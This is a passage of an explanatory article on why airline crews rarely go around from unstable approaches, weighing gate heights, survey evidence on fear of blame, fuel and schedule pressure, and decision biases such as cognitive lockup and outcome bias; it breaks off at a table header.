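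Two further experiments, with 24 other pilots, added crosswinds, reduced visibility and a choice between landing and going around. Campbell, Zaal and colleagues combined the results of all three experiments in *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*. Deviations at a height of 500 or 300 feet moved the touchdown point by at most about 100 feet along the runway and 2 feet sideways. The same kinds of deviation at 100 feet moved it by as much as 500 feet along the runway and 20 feet sideways, because pilots had enough room to correct most problems from 300 feet but not from 100.

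The researchers therefore proposed checks at 1,000, 500 and 300 feet in all weather. Crews could correct deviations after the first two, but would have to go around at 300 feet unless the aircraft met these limits:

- speed between the target and 10 knots above it
- less than one dot from the localizer and glideslope, where available
- no warning from the system that alerts crews to dangerous terrain or descent rates
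- engines running above idle

The list has no fixed limit on descent rate, because crews often descend fast briefly to regain the glideslope and because the rate at 300 feet hardly affected the landing. Campbell and colleagues added the engine requirement after pilots asked for it.

Despite the complaints about strict rules, pilots had reservations about the lower gate. Of the 24 who tried an early version of the criteria, 10 found it unacceptable and 12 wanted a height other than 300 feet. In the first experiment, 34 of the 36 pilots had been satisfied with their own airline's criteria.

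The results also warrant caution because the pilots had advantages that real crews lack. In the first two experiments, the researchers announced every deviation before the run began, so the pilots didn't have to notice it themselves. They also had no passengers or schedules to consider. In the third experiment, when the pilots could choose whether to go around, they did so in 54 percent of the runs, including many in which the researchers had deliberately made the approach unstable. An alert, forewarned pilot who is free to go around may recover well from 300 feet, but that doesn't prove that a tired crew would.

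The findings on wind are also hard to use, because Campbell and colleagues call wind the strongest influence on touchdown in the second experiment but conclude that wind and visibility had little effect compared with the state of the approach. Wind did have similar effects whatever height the run started from, and this narrower result supports using the same gates in all weather.

### What crews reported at Gatwick

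Crews also recover from unstable approaches on ordinary flights. Kaya and colleagues studied 195 safety reports that one airline's crews filed about arrivals on a single runway at London Gatwick between 2012 and 2023. Their method divides a task into linked functions, such as controlling speed or talking to the controller, and traces how doing one late or imprecisely affects the others.

Most of the variation was in controlling speed, configuring the aircraft, communicating with controllers and managing the flight path. In one case, a controller gave a crew an unusually short route to the runway. The crew used the speed brakes, panels on the wings that add drag, to stay near the right path. But the short route also made it harder to control speed and configure the aircraft on time, and the crew eventually went around. Other crews recovered from a late start by communicating well or swapping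 the roles of pilot flying and pilot monitoring.

The airline had gates at both 1,000 and 500 feet. In 43 of the 195 events, crews went around before the procedure required it, and in another 100 they complied with it. In the other 52, they broke it by landing when they should have gone around or by delaying the go-around. These included 37 flights that missed the limits at 1,000 feet, met them at 500 feet and landed. All the events ended safely, and crews described only two landings as slightly firmer than usual.

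Kaya and colleagues suggest that further research into how crews recover could allow airlines to redefine the criteria. The 37 flights are a good reason to study this, but they are weak evidence that the upper gate is unnecessary, because even a dangerous practice would probably look safe in a sample this small. If 1 in 100 such flights led to an adverse event, as in the calculation from the CAA's multiple, the chance of seeing none in 52 flights would be about 60 percent. Like other incident reports, these also can't show how often approaches go wrong in general.

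### Higher or lower gates

In 2017, Blajev and Curtis proposed new guidelines that would give crews more time to correct an approach. Crews should have selected the landing configuration by 1,000 feet and be fully stable by 500 feet, but they would have to go around only if the aircraft was still unstable at 300 feet, though a crew that missed either of the first two targets could continue only if it could realistically meet the next one. These height checks would be the same in cloud and clear weather.

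The 300-foot figure comes from an estimate of how much height an aircraft loses before it starts to climb. US certification rules allow eight seconds for the engines to provide enough power for a climb. In an extreme case, with the engines at idle and the aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute, it would lose 200 feet in that time, leaving it at 100 feet. This is a reasonable argument that a crew can go around safely from 300 feet, but it doesn't allow for a crew that hesitates.

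The proposal is less lenient than it sounds. It reduces the permitted excess speed from 20 knots above VREF to 10. In the earlier example, the second aircraft was flying at 160 knots at 500 feet with a VREF of 135, and its crew should go around at that height under either rule. The proposal would require the aircraft to slow to 145 knots by 300 feet, but at its steep angle it would cover only about half a nautical mile before then. With landing flaps and gear down, a jet on a normal approach path typically loses 10 to 20 knots per nautical mile, so this one could lose perhaps 5 to 9 knots and would still be too fast.

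The change would mainly help crews who are flying in cloud and are slightly late to stabilize. Blajev and Curtis calculate that an aircraft with a final approach speed of 140 knots could pass 1,000 feet at 165 knots and still slow down in time for the 500-foot gate. The existing rule would require it to go around at 1,000 feet, which they think replaces a small risk with a possibly larger one.

Blajev and Curtis also wanted to let crews adjust some limits in advance, within boundaries set by the airline. For example, a company might require a go-around if the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. On a long, dry runway, the crew could agree before descending to allow ten seconds, provided the spare runway exceeded a set margin. On a short or slippery runway, the limit would stay at seven seconds. They expected pilots to respect a rule more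 if it took account of such differences. Crews would still make the choice before the approach, when they have time to think.

The UK CAA is more skeptical of low gates. In a 2026 notice, it points out that the weather doesn't directly affect the aircraft's energy, so airlines should review whether a lower gate in clear weather makes flying safer. It warns that a lower gate for a visual approach "may simply create a higher risk of ..." and leave less time for the go-around. The CAA accepts that a circling approach may need a lower gate or different criteria. It also wants airlines to define which brief deviations are acceptable, much as the American researchers recommended.

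The Foundation and the CAA therefore both doubt that good weather justifies a lower gate, but the Foundation proposes lowering the compulsory go-around to 300 feet in all conditions, whereas the CAA's concern about time pressure favors a higher gate. The CAA does not discuss 300 feet, but its objection would be stronger there, because the stable aircraft in the earlier example would have only 24 seconds left before touchdown, compared with 40 at 500 feet. The review of 64 go-arounds supports the CAA, since delay was much more common in the high-risk cases. The simulator results support the Foundation, but only for crews who know what is wrong and are already correcting it.

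Blajev and Curtis's project committee wanted an operational trial before the Foundation adopted the new guidelines. Such a trial would have to compare the outcomes of mild and severe deviations at each height, including the outcomes of go-arounds. Until those data exist, the case for lower gates rests mainly on simulator results and the hope that pilots will obey a rule they agree with.

A badly placed gate could explain only part of the low compliance rate. It could account for landings from slightly unstable approaches, but US crews also landed from 84 percent of the approaches that the Commercial Aviation Safety Team classed as egregious. Few of those would pass under any of the proposed criteria unless the crew corrected them very quickly.

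## Does fear of blame explain why pilots continue?

The no-fault policy exists so that fear of getting into trouble doesn't stop pilots from going around. The best evidence on whether pilots have that fear comes from the same Presage Group survey of 2,340 pilots, done for the Flight Safety Foundation, that asked where they would set the limits. Very few expected a reprimand for going around. Pilots who described landing from an unstable approach had expected almost as much company support for a go-around as those who described going around, but they had thought the approach much less risky.

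Fear of official blame therefore probably explains little of the low compliance rate. However, Presage did not compare airlines with and without no-fault policies, and its results are weaker evidence about milder penalties, such as having to explain a go-around to a manager.

### How the survey worked

Presage ran the survey online between February and September 2012 (Smith, Jamieson and Curtis, *Why Do We Forgo the Go-Around?*, 2013). Presage recruited pilots through their associations, airlines' safety staff and social media, and promised them anonymity. Two-thirds were captains, and the median pilot had flown 10,000 hours. About a third worked in North America, and most of the rest worked in Europe, Asia and South America.

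Presage asked each pilot to recall the last event of a particular kind from the previous five years, then answer detailed questions about the minutes before the decision. The questions covered the state of the aircraft, the weather, how risky the approach had seemed and what the pilot had expected from the company. The researchers hoped that reliving the event would bring back what pilots had thought at the time, rather than explanations they came up with later.

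Presage chose which event each pilot would describe based on the pilot's previous five years. The 27 percent of the sample who had gone around from an unstable approach but never landed from one described a go-around, and the 21 percent who had only landed described a landing. Presage randomly assigned the remaining 52 percent, who had done both. Those randomly assigned to recall a go-around made up 16 percent of the whole sample, or about 370 pilots, and those assigned to recall a landing made up 36 percent, or about 840.

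Random assignment matters because pilots who always go around may be more cautious than pilots who never do, or may work for stricter airlines. If chance decides which event a pilot describes, the two groups should contain similar people with similar employers, so any large difference in their answers should come from the events or from how pilots remember them.

### What pilots expected from their companies

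Blajev and Curtis report these main results for the two randomly assigned groups. A higher rating means more of what it measures.

| Question | Scale | Recalled a go-around | Recalled a landing | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reprimands pilots for going around | Percent yes | 7 | 4 | No |
| Company reprimands pilots for landing from an unstable approach | Percent yes | 50 | 45 | No |
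| Expected company support for a go-around | 1–6 | 5.06 | 4.95 | No |
| Company pressure to land | 1–4 | 1.27 | 1.25 | No |
| Commercial pressure to land, such as schedules and connections | 1–4 | 1.43 | 1.60 | Yes |
| Peer or professional pressure to land | 1–4 | 1.55 | 1.81 | Yes |
| Intolerance of departures from the go-around policy | 1–6 | 4.59 | 4.32 | Yes |
| Anticipated a go-around | 1–6 | 4.11 | 3.29 | Yes |
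| Judged the instability risky or unmanageable | 1–6 | 4.20 | 2.36 | Yes |

Pilots were far more likely to expect a reprimand for landing than for going around. If avoiding a reprimand had been their only concern, they should have gone around. Pilots who had landed and pilots who had gone around both rated company pressure to land near the bottom of the scale. Those who had landed rated it second lowest of 16 possible influences.

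Pilots who had gone around also agreed that their company had supported the decision (5.17 out of 6) and disagreed that it had criticized them (1.48).

The small gap in expected support is more surprising. In *Why are go-around policies ineffective?*, Smith, Jamieson and Curtis (2012) propose that nine kinds of awareness lead a pilot to go around, including confidence that the company supports safety. They expected pilots who went around to score higher on all nine than pilots who continued. In the randomized comparison they scored higher on seven, but the two groups' scores for company support were almost identical, at 5.08 and 5.05.

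In their 2013 article, Smith and colleagues nevertheless write that pilots who continued had expected less company support for a go-around. This is true only if all four groups are pooled, in which case expected support averages about 5.2 for pilots reporting a go-around and 5.0 for those reporting a landing. More than half of this gap comes from the pilots who had only gone around. Of these pilots, 35 percent were based in South America, compared with 2 percent of those who had only landed, so the gap may partly reflect differences between regions or their airlines.

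The randomized gap of 0.11 is consistent with support making a small difference or none. If individual answers typically varied by about a point around the average, the true gap could be anywhere from zero to about 0.2. Even a gap of 0.2 is small next to the gap of 1.84 in how risky the approach seemed.

We can also estimate a rough upper limit on the effect of reprimands. If pilots who expect a reprimand for going around fly 5 percent of all unstable approaches, and all of them would go around without that threat, the share of unstable approaches that end in a go-around would rise from 3 percent to at most 8 percent. At least 92 percent would still end in a landing.

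### What separated the two groups

The largest difference was that pilots who landed thought the approach was less dangerous. They also reported a weaker gut feeling of threat (3.29 against 4.30) and had been less prepared for a go-around. They were no less confident that they could fly one well (5.34 against 5.29) and no more tired, but they were slightly more reluctant to deal with the work it involves.

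In hindsight, pilots who had gone around rated the aircraft's instability as the strongest influence on their decision. Those who had landed gave the highest ratings to their own experience and to the crew's competence, coordination and communication. Smith, Jameson and Curtis (2013), in *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around*, interpret this as confidence that the crew could compensate for the instability. Many pilots in the experiment on limits similarly believed they could fix excess speed on the way down.

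Part of the difference in perceived risk was probably justified, because the approaches differed. Wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, was present in 20 percent of the recalled go-arounds and 13 percent of the landings. Pilots couldn't see the runway environment well enough in 19 percent of the go-arounds and 10 percent of the landings. The runway was contaminated, for instance with snow or standing water, in 12 percent of the go-arounds and 6 percent of the landings. The aircraft was off its flight path in 70 percent of the go-arounds and 49 percent of the landings.

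Smith and colleagues argue that good weather misleads pilots into thinking they can manage an unstable approach. Good weather may also have made some of these approaches safer. But excess speed and high descent rates were about equally common in both groups, and a fast aircraft needs more runway even in clear weather. Blajev and Curtis acknowledge that the survey didn't separate high-risk approaches from low-risk ones, so it cannot show how much of the gap was due to misjudgment.

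They also report that a statistical model using only the psychological answers correctly identified which kind of event a pilot was describing 85 percent of the time. They compare this with 50 percent for guessing, but a better baseline is 57 percent, the share of pilots who described a landing, because always guessing "landing" would be right that often. The model still does much better, but its accuracy may partly reflect how pilots talk about a decision after they have made it.

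The finding on peer pressure comes closest to supporting the blame explanation. Both groups rated peer pressure low, but higher than company pressure, and pilots who had landed rated it significantly higher. In the pooled results, pilots who continued also worried more about losing face if they called for a go-around. A company's promise not to punish pilots does not stop their colleagues from thinking less of them. Still, a gap of 0.26 on a four-point scale is modest, and this concern seems to have acted alongside pilots' confidence in landing rather than in place of it.

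### What pilots felt afterwards

Many pilots who landed after an unstable approach later doubted their decision. On a six-point scale, their average agreement that they had made the right decision was 3.51, compared with 5.74 among pilots who had gone around. The pilots who landed leaned toward agreeing that they should have decided differently (4.15, against 1.43 after a go-around). They were more divided on whether they had taken a needless risk, with an average of 3.26.

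A bad landing doesn't seem to be the reason. Most pilots described the landing as normal and denied that it had been hard or off the centerline. Smith and colleagues write that pilots reported long landings, but the average response of 2.42 out of 6 means they mostly disagreed with that description too.

Fear of punishment doesn't explain the regret either. Pilots who had landed reported little criticism from the company (2.22) and about as little support (2.18). They apparently disapproved of their own decision even though the company had said little about it.

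Agreement with the company's policy was almost the same in both randomized groups, at 4.29 and 4.24, which makes it harder to argue that pilots land simply because they reject the rule. Blajev and Curtis suspect that complaints about unrealistic criteria are partly a rationalization, which pilots then carry into the next unstable approach. They also think it unlikely that a pilot on final approach anticipates the regret in time to affect the decision.

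The regret also does not necessarily change what pilots do later. Fewer than half of those who recalled a landing (43 percent) said the event had changed their views on going around, though this was about twice the share among those who recalled a go-around.

### How far to trust the comparison

Presage assigned pilots a type of past event to recall. It did not randomly tell some crews to expect blame and then observe whether they landed. The survey can therefore show what pilots associate with each decision, but it gives much weaker evidence about what caused the decision.

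The design also makes some of the similar answers less informative than they look. Whether a company reprimands pilots is a general fact about the company. If random assignment gives both groups similar employers, they should answer that question similarly even if fear of a reprimand strongly affects what pilots do. The relevant finding in those rows of the table is therefore that so few pilots expected blame for going around, not that the two groups agreed.

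Comparing pilots who had only gone around with pilots who had only landed is a more useful way to see whether employers matter. Three percent of the first group and 4 percent of the second said their company reprimands pilots for going around, while 46 and 43 percent said it reprimands them for landing from an unstable approach. Pilots were not randomly assigned to these groups, which differ in other ways, but the comparison gives no sign that pilots who land work for more punitive companies.

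The questions about support and pressure during the recalled event don't have this problem, because the answers could vary from one flight to another. Their weakness is that some pilots were describing another pilot's decision, and perhaps felt less exposed to blame for it. Only 59 percent of the pilots recalling a landing had personally decided to continue, compared with 73 percent of those recalling a go-around who had personally decided to go around.

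Another weakness is that the pilots were recalling events that were on average more than three years old, and they all knew how the flight had ended. A safe landing may make an approach seem less risky afterward, while a pilot who went around has a reason to remember the approach as dangerous. Regret could have the opposite effect, making pilots more willing to admit that they had taken a risk.

Smith and colleagues checked whether pilots were justifying themselves by comparing the reasons pilots gave in hindsight with their accounts of the event. The two matched closely, so they concluded that there was little rationalization. But the same people gave both sets of answers in the same survey, and a pilot who had settled on a convenient version of events would probably have given matching answers too.

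#### The unequal groups

It is also unclear why one randomized group was more than twice the size of the other, which had about 370 pilots. If each of the roughly 1,200 pilots had been equally likely to be assigned to either group, each group would have had about 600 pilots, and almost never fewer than 550.

Neither the original 2012 paper nor the Foundation's final report explains the uneven split. Presage may have deliberately asked more pilots about landings because it most wanted to understand those decisions. A fixed split of 30 to 70 would do no harm. But if many pilots gave up when asked to recall a go-around, or if the researchers later moved people between groups, the remaining pilots might no longer be comparable.

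The groups also differ by region. Of the pilots recalling a go-around, 27 percent were based in Asia and 2 percent in South America. Of those recalling a landing, 14 percent were based in Asia and 11 percent in South America. Random assignment at fixed odds should give both groups roughly the same regional mix, whatever the odds are. One possible innocent explanation is that Presage changed the odds during the survey, while airlines in different regions were joining it.

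Regional differences alone could not explain the main result, the gap in perceived risk. The regional mix of the two groups differs by about 15 percent of their members. Even if those pilots had answered at opposite ends of the six-point scale, they would account for a difference of only 0.75 between the group averages, less than half the gap. The gap is also similar when comparing pilots who had only gone around (4.53) with those who had only landed (2.39). The smaller differences, including those in peer and commercial pressure, are much less certain.

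#### Who answered

Finally, the pilots were volunteers, and Blajev and Curtis put the participation rate at 34 percent. Airlines that forwarded the survey to their pilots may also tend to treat go-arounds sensibly. Pilots at more punitive airlines may have been less likely to hear about the survey or to trust its promise of anonymity. The true share who expect a reprimand for going around could therefore be higher than 4 to 7 percent. Recruiting through associations and social media should have reduced this bias, because pilots could take part without their employer's help.

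### Penalties short of a reprimand

A company can discourage go-arounds without reprimanding anyone. A pilot who has to write a report, explain the extra fuel use or take a call from a manager after going around might still truthfully answer that the company does not reprimand pilots for it.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team lists an airline's reporting requirements for go-arounds among the influences on a crew's decision whether to go around, along with company pressure to meet schedules and other operational goals. A report may help the airline learn why the approach went wrong. But if a crew has to write one after a go-around and not after an unstable landing, the safer choice creates more work. The team did not measure how much this affects the decision.

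Pilots have worried about having to explain a go-around. In 2013, USMCFLYR, a member of a forum for airline pilots, opened the thread *To go-around or not.....that is the question* by asking whether pilots were afraid of going around and could expect to be "called on the carpet" for it. The question shows that the concern existed, but not that airlines were reprimanding pilots for going around.

#### Fuel

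There is better evidence of informal pressure over fuel, which limits how long a crew has for a second attempt. *Go-around Decision Making*, an online article, links the now-widespread tight fuel policies to the commercial pressure some pilots feel when deciding whether to continue.

*Low-Cost Airline Pilots on Exercising Fuel-Loading Policies* (Dinler, Bollock and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven pilots from three low-cost US airlines. Several described pressure to keep extra fuel to a minimum and the work involved in calculating, requesting and justifying more. At one airline, captains could not add more than 300 pounds without consulting a dispatcher, the employee on the ground who plans the flight with them. Others were less concerned. One said dispatchers were happy to add fuel if given a reason, and another rarely saw a flight leave with the bare minimum.

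An airline and its pilots can see the same policy very differently. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Part 121 flight crew discouraged from uploading additional discretionary fuel* describes a confidential complaint from pilots that their airline was discouraging them from loading extra fuel under the guise of reducing emissions. The airline replied that it had contacted only a small number of pilots, to support "education and learning". Even if that was the intention, a pilot who receives such a call may well load less fuel next time.

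These accounts concern fuel before departure, and none of them shows that a crew landed from an unstable approach because of fuel pressure. After an airliner overran a runway in Istanbul in February 2020, killing three people, Turkish media asked whether the airline's fuel policy had discouraged a go-around. Two aircraft ahead of the airliner had gone around because of the weather. But Dinler and colleagues note that the official investigation did not identify fuel pressure as a contributing factor.

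In the Presage survey, fuel had little influence on whether pilots went around or landed. Pilots rated its influence 1.25 out of 4 when they recalled a go-around and 1.38 when they recalled a landing, and the difference was not significant. Fuel policies could still matter on a few flights with little fuel in reserve, but they are unlikely to explain why crews land from so many unstable approaches on ordinary days.

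#### Passengers, schedules and reports

Pressure from passengers is harder to interpret. On a six-point scale, pilots gave it moderate ratings of 3.61 for a go-around and 3.80 for a landing, again not a significant difference. The highest rating, 4.26, came from pilots who had only gone around, who apparently felt the pressure and went around anyway. Commercial pressure, which included schedules and passengers' connections, differed significantly between the randomized groups, but only by 0.17 on a four-point scale.

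Pilots may also distrust a written promise because of what they have seen elsewhere in the company. CHIRP's *ATAB Edition 155* (2025), a bulletin from Britain's confidential reporting program for aviation, describes an airline employee who perceived a "punitive culture" and wrote to CHIRP for fear of retribution over an internal safety report. The case wasn't about a go-around, but an employee who doubts the company's promises about safety reports has little reason to believe its promise about go-arounds.

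Cases like this show that some fear of blame persists despite official policy. They can't show how common it is, because people write to confidential programs when something has gone wrong. The Presage survey, which was also anonymous, had a much larger sample and found little sign that such fear is widespread. It may still be important at particular airlines, and an industry-wide average would hide that.

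### Could the promise still be necessary?

The survey doesn't show that airlines could safely drop their no-fault policies. Pilots may expect little blame because their airlines have promised not to blame them and have kept that promise. If so, the policies have removed one obstacle to going around and left others in place.

The survey can't show whether protection from blame makes pilots more likely to go around, because it covers only protected pilots. If, hypothetically, crews went around from 1 percent of unstable approaches without protection and 3 percent with it, the policy would have tripled the rate. A survey of protected pilots would still find that few feared blame and nearly all landed. It would find the same if the policy had no effect on the rate.

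To separate these possibilities, researchers would need pilots who lack no-fault protection, or flight data from before and after an airline introduced it. This comparison is difficult because most airlines now preach the no-fault go-around, as Albright points out. The Presage sample included about 100 pilots who said their company reprimands people for going around, but the published results don't compare them with the others. Even that comparison could offer only a rough answer, because the group is small and the pilots' employers may differ in many other ways.

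The no-fault promise is probably not enough by itself, because it can change the outcome only when a pilot already thinks a go-around may be right and hesitates over the consequences. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that crews seriously consider going around on 10 of every 100 unstable approaches and do so on 3. Removing all remaining fear could then produce at most 7 more go-arounds. On the other 90 approaches, the promise would have no effect because the crew sees no danger to avoid. The low risk ratings among pilots who landed suggest that many real approaches are like those 90.

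The no-fault promise also does nothing to discourage landing from an unstable approach. IATA's model policy addresses this by requiring management to follow up when a crew should have gone around and didn't. About half the pilots in the survey said their companies reprimand people for such landings, but those who had landed this way reported little reaction of any kind. Curtis told a safety conference in 2014 that pilots saw "no disincentive" to continuing, meaning that they expected no feedback either way, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. These pilots faced little risk of blame whether they went around or landed.

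## What makes a crew carry on in the last minute?

Pilots who land from an unstable approach usually know that something is wrong. Blajev and Curtis report that in the Presage survey, 71 percent of pilots who recalled landing after flying more than 20 knots above VREF said the crew had considered or discussed the excess speed. When the gear or flaps were not set for landing, the figure was 64 percent. The figures were higher for pilots who went around (83 and 81 percent), but the difference is too small for inattention alone to explain why nearly all crews land.

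Ignorance of the rule doesn't explain why crews carry on either. In *Impulsivity modulates pilot decision making under uncertainty* (Behrend, Dehais and Koechlin, 2017), 40 pilots from one airline took a written test with 18 approaches drawn from real events. Five flight instructors had agreed that crews should continue 8 of the approaches and break off 4. They disagreed about the other 6, in which at least one value was right at the limit. For the 4 approaches the instructors would break off, 90 percent of the pilots' answers were to break off and 4 percent were to continue. For the 6 borderline approaches, 54 percent were to continue.

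These pilots had unlimited time and no aircraft to fly, and they knew the researchers were studying how they judged the criteria. They may also have given the correct answer rather than described what they usually do. Still, the gap between 90 percent on paper and about 3 percent in flight suggests that something about the approach itself changes the decision.

Psychologists call the result a plan continuation error, which Causse, Dehais and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of emotion on pilot decision-making*, define as failing to revise a flight plan despite growing evidence that it is no longer safe. It also happens in bad weather. Causse and colleagues cite an MIT study of about 2,000 approaches in thunderstorm conditions, in which two out of three crews carried on to land. Singh (2025), in *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots*, reviews several possible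 causes, including the pull of a nearly finished task, the effort already spent, the way pilots think about a go-around, and time pressure. The experiments on these causes differ a good deal in how closely they resemble a landing.

### A nearly finished task

Cognitive lockup is the tendency to deal with problems one after another, even when a later one is more urgent. In *The effect of time pressure and task completion*, Schreuder and Mioch tested it on 46 people, mostly students and staff of a Dutch research institute, who had to put out fires on a simulated ship. To find the right treatment for an ordinary fire, a participant asked up to four yes-or-no questions and waited four seconds for each answer. In the test scenarios, an urgent fire broke out after either the first question or the third. Participants gained three points for putting out the urgent fire and lost three if they failed,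 compared with one point either way for the ordinary fire. Anyone who dealt with the ordinary fire first lost the urgent one.

Participants finished the ordinary fire first in 11 percent of scenarios when the urgent fire appeared after the first question, and in 43 percent when it appeared after the third. They also took longer to turn to the urgent fire when it appeared later, averaging 5.9 seconds compared with 4.1.

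In half of the scenarios, the ordinary fire had a generous limit of 55 seconds, so participants could have dealt with the urgent fire, come back and scored the full four points. They still finished the ordinary fire first about as often as when its time was running out. When time was short, finishing first could have been a reasonable gamble, because participants couldn't see how long the urgent fire would wait and, with one question left, might have hoped to save both. They had little reason to take that gamble when they had 55 seconds, so this is fairly good evidence that being close to the end keeps people on a task.

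On a two-hour flight, a crew at the 500-foot gate has completed more than 99 percent of the trip. Earlier research cited by Schreuder and Mioch suggests that the effect grows as a task nears its end. If so, it could be stronger on final approach than in the experiment, though nobody seems to have measured this in a cockpit. The comparison is also imperfect, because the ordinary fire would still be there after the urgent one, whereas a crew that goes around has to fly the whole approach again.

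Nearness to the end is easy to confuse with sunk cost, the reluctance to waste time or money already spent. Singh lists both, and on an approach they always occur together. Schreuder and Mioch summarize earlier experiments with the same fire task in which Meij (2004) separated the two. People who had invested a lot tended to stay with the first fire if they were nearly finished, but to abandon it if they still had far to go. If sunk cost were the main cause, both groups should have stayed. Being close to landing therefore probably influences a pilot more than the time already spent flying.

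### Does time pressure make it worse?

Singh's review first says Schreuder and Mioch found that tight time limits significantly increased cognitive lockup, but later says twice that time pressure alone had little effect. The later statements are right, because participants were as likely to stay with the ordinary fire when they had 55 seconds to put it out as when they had 20 or 25.

Experiments with pilots suggest the opposite. *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup* (2011) measured how long 16 pilots in a realistic simulator took to start a new, high-priority task. The results suggested that both time pressure and a larger number of tasks made lockup more likely. In *Does Cognitive Lockup Depend on the Situation, on the Person* (Jipp, Möhlenbrink and colleagues, 2011), pilots flew two approaches in which an autopilot failed and the runway then changed. When these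 events came later, leaving less time to brief the new approach, pilots strayed further from their route. Jipp and colleagues interpret this as lockup, but pilots with less time to prepare might fly less accurately for other reasons.

The two kinds of experiment may not conflict. Schreuder and Mioch used a fixed deadline and warned that their result might not hold where the deadline keeps changing. A crew that is high and fast has to slow down, extend the flaps, run the checklist and talk to the controller in the time left before the gate, and each delay makes the remaining tasks harder. This kind of time pressure could plausibly keep a crew busy fixing the approach when it should be deciding whether to abandon it.

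Going around would relieve the pressure by giving the crew about ten more minutes to prepare. But the first minute of a go-around is very busy, so a pilot who is already overloaded may see it as more work rather than as relief.

### What a go-around costs

A go-around always takes extra fuel, time and effort, whereas landing from an unstable approach usually does no harm. People generally take more risks to avoid a sure loss than to secure a gain of the same size. Singh applies this to pilots and argues that a crew will be more reluctant to divert if it thinks of its task as landing at the destination, because diverting then counts as failure.

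Causse and colleagues tested the effect of such costs directly. They showed 12 non-pilots a simplified version of the instrument that displays an aircraft's deviation from the localizer and glideslope, and asked them to land or go around. Some displays were clear, with markers either near the center, where landing always succeeded, or far from it, where landing always failed. Others were ambiguous, with markers in between, where landing succeeded half the time, though participants didn't know the odds.

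In one condition, participants learned only whether each decision had been correct. In the other, they also won or lost money:

| Decision | Would landing have succeeded? | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Yes | +€5 |
| Land | No | −€2 |
| Go around | Yes | −€5 |
| Go around | No | −€2 |

On ambiguous displays, landing was therefore worth €1.50 on average and going around cost €3.50. Participants landed on 31 percent of these displays without money at stake and 70 percent with it, and they decided faster when there was money. Six other people did the same task in a brain scanner, and their landings rose from 46 to 66 percent with money. In *Reward and Uncertainty Favor Risky Decision-Making in Pilots*, Causse and colleagues report the same pattern in a similar experiment with 19 pilots, whose heart rates were also higher when money was involved.

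Causse and colleagues conclude that the negative emotions associated with a go-around temporarily impair rational decision-making. In the scanner, activity shifted from a brain region associated with reasoning toward one associated with emotion. This is weak evidence, because the researchers scanned only six people and did not correct statistically for the many brain regions they compared. The participants' choices don't require an emotional explanation, since landing on every ambiguous display was the best way to make money. Participants landed less often, perhaps because the researchers had told them that safety was essential.

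The payments also limit what the experiment shows about unstable approaches. When the markers were far from the center, a crash and a go-around each cost €2, so participants had no financial reason to land. The experiment shows that incentives can decide a borderline case, but it didn't test whether they would persuade someone to land from a plainly bad approach. It also didn't isolate the effect of framing, which would require giving two groups identical payments, described to one as losses and to the other as missed gains.

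Airlines have occasionally created such incentives unintentionally. Causse and colleagues mention a now-defunct airline that paid passengers a dollar for every minute their flight was late, until one of its crews tried to land through a thunderstorm and crashed. Incentives this direct are probably rare, since most pilots in the Presage survey reported little commercial pressure of any kind. Crews much more often face the ordinary burden of flying a second approach.

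### Waiting to see

A crew that hasn't decided what to do continues toward the runway by default. Behrend and Dehais (2020), in *How role assignment impacts decision-making in high-risk environments*, observed this with 62 pilots from one airline in Airbus simulators. At 700 feet, the cockpit display began to show a tailwind of about 17 knots, above the aircraft's limit of 10, while the controller kept reporting a wind within limits. The airline's procedures allowed the pilots to land or go around.

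Of the 62 pilots, 47 percent chose to go around. But 95 percent of those decided below 200 feet, on average at about 100 feet and roughly eight seconds after passing the height at which they had to see the runway. Most pilots said afterward that they had deliberately waited as long as possible, hoping the wind would calm down near the ground.

Waiting can be sensible because it may give the crew better information, but each second also makes a go-around harder and leaves less time to fly it. By the time the crew knows enough to decide, the aircraft is almost on the runway and landing may seem simpler. Pilots who believe they can correct excess speed on the way down have a similar reason to wait.

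Some pilots may decide much earlier. *Investigating Pilot's Decision Making When Facing an Unstabilized Approach* (Reynal, Rister and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that tracked the eye movements of ten airline pilots, who each flew an unstable approach to Hamburg in a Boeing 737 simulator. Five landed and five went around. Those who landed spent more time looking at the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude and gives steering commands, while those who went around looked more at the navigation display. Reynal and colleagues infer that pilots decide long before they act. With only five pilots in each group, the evidence is only suggestive, and different habits of looking at the instruments could also have led to different decisions.

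In both experiments, about half of the pilots went around. In the FAA and NASA simulator tests, the share was 54 percent when pilots had a choice. These rates are far above the 3 percent on real flights, so simulators seem to leave out much of what makes crews land.

### What uneventful landings teach

Most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing, which gives a pilot who ignored the gate a reason to continue the next time. The fire experiment gave participants the opposite feedback, because those who ignored the urgent fire lost it and lost points. When participants met the same kind of scenario again, the share who finished the ordinary fire first fell from 34 to 21 percent.

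The experience is very weak evidence about rare events. If 1 in 100 landings from an unstable approach leads to an adverse event, as in the earlier calculation, a pilot who has made 100 such landings still has a 37 percent chance of a clean record. If unstable approaches were as safe as stable ones (1 in 10,000), the chance would be 99 percent. A clean record should therefore make the pilot only somewhat more confident that unstable approaches are harmless, though it would be natural to treat it as proof.

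A good result can also lead people to judge the decision behind it too favorably, which psychologists call outcome bias. PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* describes research that found this bias in experienced pilots. If a captain lands safely from an approach that was 25 knots too fast, both pilots may remember good handling rather than a broken rule.

The Presage results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Pilots who had only landed from unstable approaches in the previous five years rated the influence of their own experience on the decision at 2.85 out of 4, compared with 2.44 for pilots who had only gone around. But the two groups differ in other ways, and many of those who landed regretted it, so a safe landing doesn't reassure everyone. A convincing test would follow the same pilots through several years of flight data to see whether each uneventful landing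 made them more likely to land from the next unstable approach. Airlines have the necessary recordings, but none seems to have published such an analysis.

Blajev and Curtis think that a whole airline can learn the same lesson, until landing from an unstable approach becomes normal.

### The second pilot

An airliner has a second pilot partly so that someone can interrupt a colleague who is too absorbed in the landing. In the Presage survey, 56 percent of pilots who went around recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13 percent of those who landed. Blajev and Curtis take this as evidence that crews that landed made poor use of each other.

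The figures also allow a rough estimate of how often a prompt works. If they apply to unstable approaches in general, and crews go around from 3 percent of those, then 1,000 unstable approaches would divide as follows:

| | Someone prompted a go-around | Nobody did | Total |
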